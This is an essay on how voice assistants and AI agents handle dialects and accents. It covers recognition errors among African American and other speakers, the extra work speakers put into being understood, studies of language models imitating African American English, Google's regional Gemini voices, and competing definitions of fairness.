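| Gulf Coast | 61 | African American, French Creole | 52% | 38% | 36% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | Caribbean Hispanic, Black | 63% | 40% | 26% |
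| Tucson | 25 | Native American | 72% | 60% | 44% |

The sites are hard to compare because the researchers recruited differently at each one. Some Atlanta participants came from a conference of Black engineers, and most Miami Beach participants were young. But people at every site reported these problems, and some took the errors personally. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," one Atlanta participant said. A participant in Tucson knew the errors weren't their own fault but still wondered each time what they had done wrong.

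### One-sided accommodation

People routinely adjust their speech to their listener, which linguists call accommodation. A Glaswegian may say *yous* to a sister and *you* to a visitor from London, and slow down if the visitor looks confused. Accommodation can be deliberate or unconscious, and people do it to be understood, to seem friendly, or to meet expectations of correct speech.

When two people talk, both usually adjust. The visitor listens harder and soon learns what *the night* means. If a recogniser doesn't learn from the conversation, the speaker has to do all the adjusting, and do it again with the next request.

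Liang and Wassink asked 129 participants, at every site except Atlanta, about specific adjustments they made to their speech when using a voice assistant. Of these, 73% said they spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. Across all four sites, 27% said they imitated the assistant. Speakers of a standard variety also raise their voices at their phones, so the answers about switching to another variety are the most informative. "I put on my white voice when I use it," said one person from the Gulf Coast. Another said that speaking slowly, as if to a foreigner, worked but felt like a compromise.

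Error rates don't measure this work because the recogniser receives only the adjusted speech, and people who have given up do not appear in a company's recordings. Half of Liang and Wassink's participants, and 80% in Tucson, said they stop using the technology when it fails. But they had all reported using it regularly, so many probably meant they give up on a particular task or product.

### Four policies for an agent's voice

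Better recognition would relieve speakers of much of this adjusting, but an agent also has to reply in some variety. Suppose a woman from Newcastle rings a dental practice and an agent answers. The developer could have chosen any of these policies:

| Policy | What she hears | What the developer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| One standard voice | The standard variety, as every caller does | One voice, and recognition of people who speak like it |
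| Matching | Newcastle English, because software has detected hers | Detecting varieties and speaking them |
| A menu | The voice she has picked | Speaking many varieties |
| Broad understanding, one voice | The standard variety, but she can talk as she does at home | Recognising many varieties |

The case for one standard voice is mainly practical. Schools and broadcasters have made the standard variety familiar even to people who don't speak it, so it is probably the one most callers can follow. The developer can test a single voice thoroughly, never has to guess where a caller comes from, and doesn't risk imitating the caller's dialect badly. The drawback is that callers who speak differently have to adapt to the agent, and are reminded again which speech counts as correct.

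An agent that matched the speaker's variety would share the work of adjusting, as a human receptionist might. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which professionals had better rapport with clients who shared characteristics such as ethnicity with them. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, about Black older adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information, also argues for designing assistants with users' culture in mind.

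To match a caller's variety, an agent first has to identify it, and speech language models have been poor at naming accents. Even a good detector could lead the agent to the wrong variety, because people may speak differently to machines than they usually do. Someone who puts on a "white voice" for Siri, for example, would be answered in a white voice. Many callers would also resent the assumption an agent makes if it switches to African American English because they sound Black.

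A menu lets users, who know best what they want, choose the agent's variety, so the software doesn't have to infer their origins. They can also choose one variety for a recipe and another for a bank transfer. But the company still decides which varieties are on the menu and which one is the default. One option per country may suit hardly anybody, as an Indian participant in the interviews on cloned voices found.

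Having the agent understand many varieties but speak in one voice removes most of the burden on callers without any risk of mimicry. It is also the hardest policy to carry out, because current recognition gaps are so large. And it doesn't quite settle how the agent should speak, because the agent still has to be able to say a caller's words to confirm her message accurately. If the woman dictates a message containing *wor* and the agent reads it back as *our*, it has corrected her English.

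### What African American English speakers chose

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety they would want a language model to use in seven situations, such as dealing with a customer-service bot or taking an online course. They could choose Mainstream US English, African American English, automatic detection or a switch they controlled, or say they had no preference as long as the system worked.

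Mainstream US English and the switch were the most popular answers. People leaned towards the mainstream variety in formal situations, particularly email, and were more open to African American English in casual ones. They were more accepting of automatic detection for completing text messages than for other uses. That makes sense, because a customer-service bot speaks for a company, but a model that completes someone's text is writing as that person, so a suggestion in the wrong variety is useless.

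Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want at least the option of African American English. This slightly overstates the result, because many respondents chose the mainstream variety, though having the option wouldn't inconvenience them if the mainstream variety were the default. Most of the situations involved text, and most respondents had been to college, so the answers may not apply to spoken agents or to everyone who uses the dialect.

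The researchers also tested whether language models write the dialect convincingly. They gave three models the beginning of an answer from an interview with a Black American and had each one continue it. Black Americans then rated the continuations on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), without knowing which ones came from a model.

| Who continued the answer | Has features of African American English | Sounds like a Black American | Sounds like mockery |
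|---|---|---|---|
| The real speaker | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |

Sandoval and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' dialect was about as authentic as real speech. But a model that sounds more like a Black American than actual Black Americans do may be exaggerating the dialect. The differences in the mockery column are not statistically significant. When the models continued social media posts instead, though, Llama scored significantly higher for mockery than the real posts did (0.14 versus −0.79).

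Averages also hide the worst cases. One rater strongly agreed that a passage by Mixtral, full of spellings such as *wuz* and *tuh*, was mocking. Most Americans pronounce *was* as *wuz*, so the spelling adds nothing about the dialect and only makes the speaker look uneducated.

### A familiar voice with standard wording

Finch and colleagues studied dialect separately from accent, which makes their work especially useful for deciding how an agent should speak. They took 100 written dialogues, such as a patient talking to a doctor, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English. Twelve students rated the results. All of them had grown up with the dialect and used it often.

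The standard English version did best on every measure, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. The heavy version, which averaged more than three changes per turn to imitate pronunciation, did worst. The researchers had specified a middle-aged African American woman, but raters said most of the models sounded like a young man.

The results were different for speech. Eight students listened to dialogues in which the chatbot had either a standard American voice or one cloned from an African American speaker. The best combination was the African American voice with standard wording. Compared with the standard voice, listeners found it easier to communicate with, more like themselves and better suited to its role, and they would rather use it. With a little dialect in the wording, the chatbot still seemed warmer than the standard one, but heavy dialect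 again did badly.

These improvements were modest, and the study had only one voice for each accent, so the students may have liked that particular speaker rather than the accent. The synthesiser may also have struggled with the respelled words, which would count against heavy dialect regardless of what listeners thought of the dialect itself.

The human side of every dialogue was in standard English, and in the spoken version it also had a standard American voice, so the students were judging an agent that used African American English with somebody who didn't. That would be unusual between people, and it doesn't test how students respond when an agent matches the user's dialect. The agent might do better if the user spoke the dialect first, and Finch and colleagues suggest adapting the agent's dialect turn by turn to the user's speech.

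### Why people may value a dialect but not want it from a machine

A dialect can have what sociolinguists call covert prestige. Its speakers value it as a sign of belonging, even if they would call the standard variety more correct when asked. When a cousin says *she happy*, the missing *is* suggests a shared background. A chatbot has no such background, so the same words may sound like a false claim to one. An accent without the dialect's grammar or slang perhaps suggests a shared background less strongly, which would fit the students' preference for a familiar voice with standard wording.

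Dialect speakers also shift between styles, and knowing when to shift is part of knowing the dialect. Someone who uses African American English with friends may avoid it with a doctor. A model told to use the dialect in every reply will often use it in the wrong place, even if each sentence is grammatical. This could explain why the rewritten chatbots scored so much lower on trustworthiness and suitability.

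Stereotyping is a third explanation. People have long imitated African American English to make fun of its speakers, including on social media, where language models may have picked up some of their examples of the dialect. If a model learned a stock character from these imitations, that would explain why it makes a middle-aged woman sound like a young man.

People may also have come to expect standard English because, as Finch and colleagues point out, technology has nearly always used it. If so, their preferences could change as they hear other varieties from machines, which would make today's surveys a poor guide to what they will want in five years.

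An experiment could help tell these explanations apart. Speakers of African American English would write and record an agent's lines for a casual and a formal setting, which should remove most of the stereotyping. The researchers would tell half the listeners that they were hearing an AI agent and the other half that they were hearing people. If caricature is the main problem, both groups should like the recordings. If the problem is a machine sounding like a member of the community, the listeners who think they are hearing an agent should like the recordings less. Repeating the test after a month of use would show how much of the reaction was habit.

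### Regional voices in Gemini

On 16 November 2026, Google began adding 66 regional voices to the Gemini app, letting users choose what Joshi (2026), in *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app*, calls a "natural, local dialect". According to *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026), the voices cover American, British and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean. The British voices include Newcastle, Liverpool, Birmingham, Scottish, Welsh and Multicultural London English.

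Google mostly describes accent rather than dialect. The company worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and aimed not to exaggerate regional differences. Amazon's doorbell company Ring, by contrast, put local slang into some of its Scottish greetings. Google's approach resembles the combination that did best in Finch and colleagues' study, but that study covered one ethnic variety in the United States and is weak evidence about Newcastle or Korea. Keverenge mentions that Google's early demonstrations were warmly received, but this doesn't show that people will keep using the voices.

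The menu is also awkward to use. Keverenge reports that Google does not label the voices by region and that asking Gemini which accent it is using doesn't help. A user from Newcastle may have to listen to more than ten British voices to find the local one. Gemini has also had trouble keeping to one accent during a conversation, and Google has not confirmed that the update fixes this.

Unlabelled lists of voices will not work for much longer. In December Google announced Gemini 4 Live, which has more than 2,000 voices (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). Google is reportedly also working on a feature that would let users describe the voice and accent they want (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch*). Describing a voice would be easier than browsing a list, but it could bring back stereotypes,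 because someone who asks for "a Newcastle accent" will get whatever the model associates with that phrase.

Regional voices could increase recognition errors. If people adjust their speech to machines as they do to one another, a user who hears a Newcastle voice may switch to broader Newcastle English, which the recogniser may handle less well. A company that adds a regional voice should test recognition on people talking to that voice.

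The evidence so far favors combining several of the policies. The agent should understand as many varieties as possible, reply by default in a widely understood voice with standard wording, let people choose another accent, and use dialect grammar and slang with those who ask for them. Automatic matching has the weakest support, except perhaps when the agent is drafting a message in the user's name.

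This conclusion rests mostly on studies of African American English. Speakers of regional dialects may feel differently, particularly where a local accent carries less stigma. An agent that matches the accent of second-language speakers could easily sound like it is mocking them, and slower speech or simpler wording may help them more.

### When fairness criteria disagree

Whether such an agent treats its users fairly depends on what one compares. At least four criteria are plausible:

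- *Equal word error:* the recogniser gets the same share of words wrong for every group.
- *Equal task success:* every group is equally likely to get what it asked for.
- *Equal effort:* no group has to repeat itself or alter its speech more than another.
- *A say for the community:* the people affected help to decide what developers collect, build and count as good enough.

A standard of equal word error or equal task success leaves out how hard people had to work to be understood. A standard of equal effort includes that work, but developers can't easily tell whether someone is speaking naturally without a recording of how they talk at home. A company could also equalise effort by making everybody repeat every request, so the amount of effort matters as well as the gap between groups.

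Imagine an assistant that people in London and Newcastle use to send messages. Most of the Newcastle users have learned to put on a more standard accent. The company then improves recognition of Newcastle speech, and they stop bothering:

| | London | Newcastle, before | Newcastle, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate on real requests | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Messages that reach the right person with the right meaning | 95% | 95% | 95% |
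| Requests for which people alter their speech | 5% | 80% | 10% |

If fairness means equal word error rates, the update has created a gap where there was none. If it means equal task success, nothing has changed, and if it means equal effort, the assistant has become much fairer. The update did improve the recogniser. Its error rate on natural Newcastle speech might have fallen from 25% to 10%, but the company could not see that in its logs, because people rarely spoke naturally to the old version.

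In this case effort seems a better guide than the number of errors, because people can now talk normally and still get their messages through. In a courtroom or a clinic, the extra errors could matter more than the effort saved. Testing the system on the same recordings of natural speech before and after the update would at least keep the company from mistaking an improvement for a setback.

The figures don't measure whether the community had a say. Newcastle users might object that the company trained on their calls without asking, even if they like the result. Liang and Wassink found that 75% of their participants would give recordings of their voices to improve recognition. They argue that companies should in return pay fairly and share decisions. Recognition errors had left one Atlanta participant feeling "embarrassed, sad, and defeated", but the participant was willing to help and expected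 compensation.

Giving a community a say requires deciding who speaks for it. A Black community board in Seattle reviewed Liang and Wassink's questionnaire, but none of the four study sites was in Seattle, and most of the Tucson participants were Native American. Members of one community can also disagree, as respondents to Sandoval and colleagues' survey did about which variety a model should use. A board can reasonably decide who may use a collection of recordings, since that needs a single answer, but each person can choose the accent of their own assistant.
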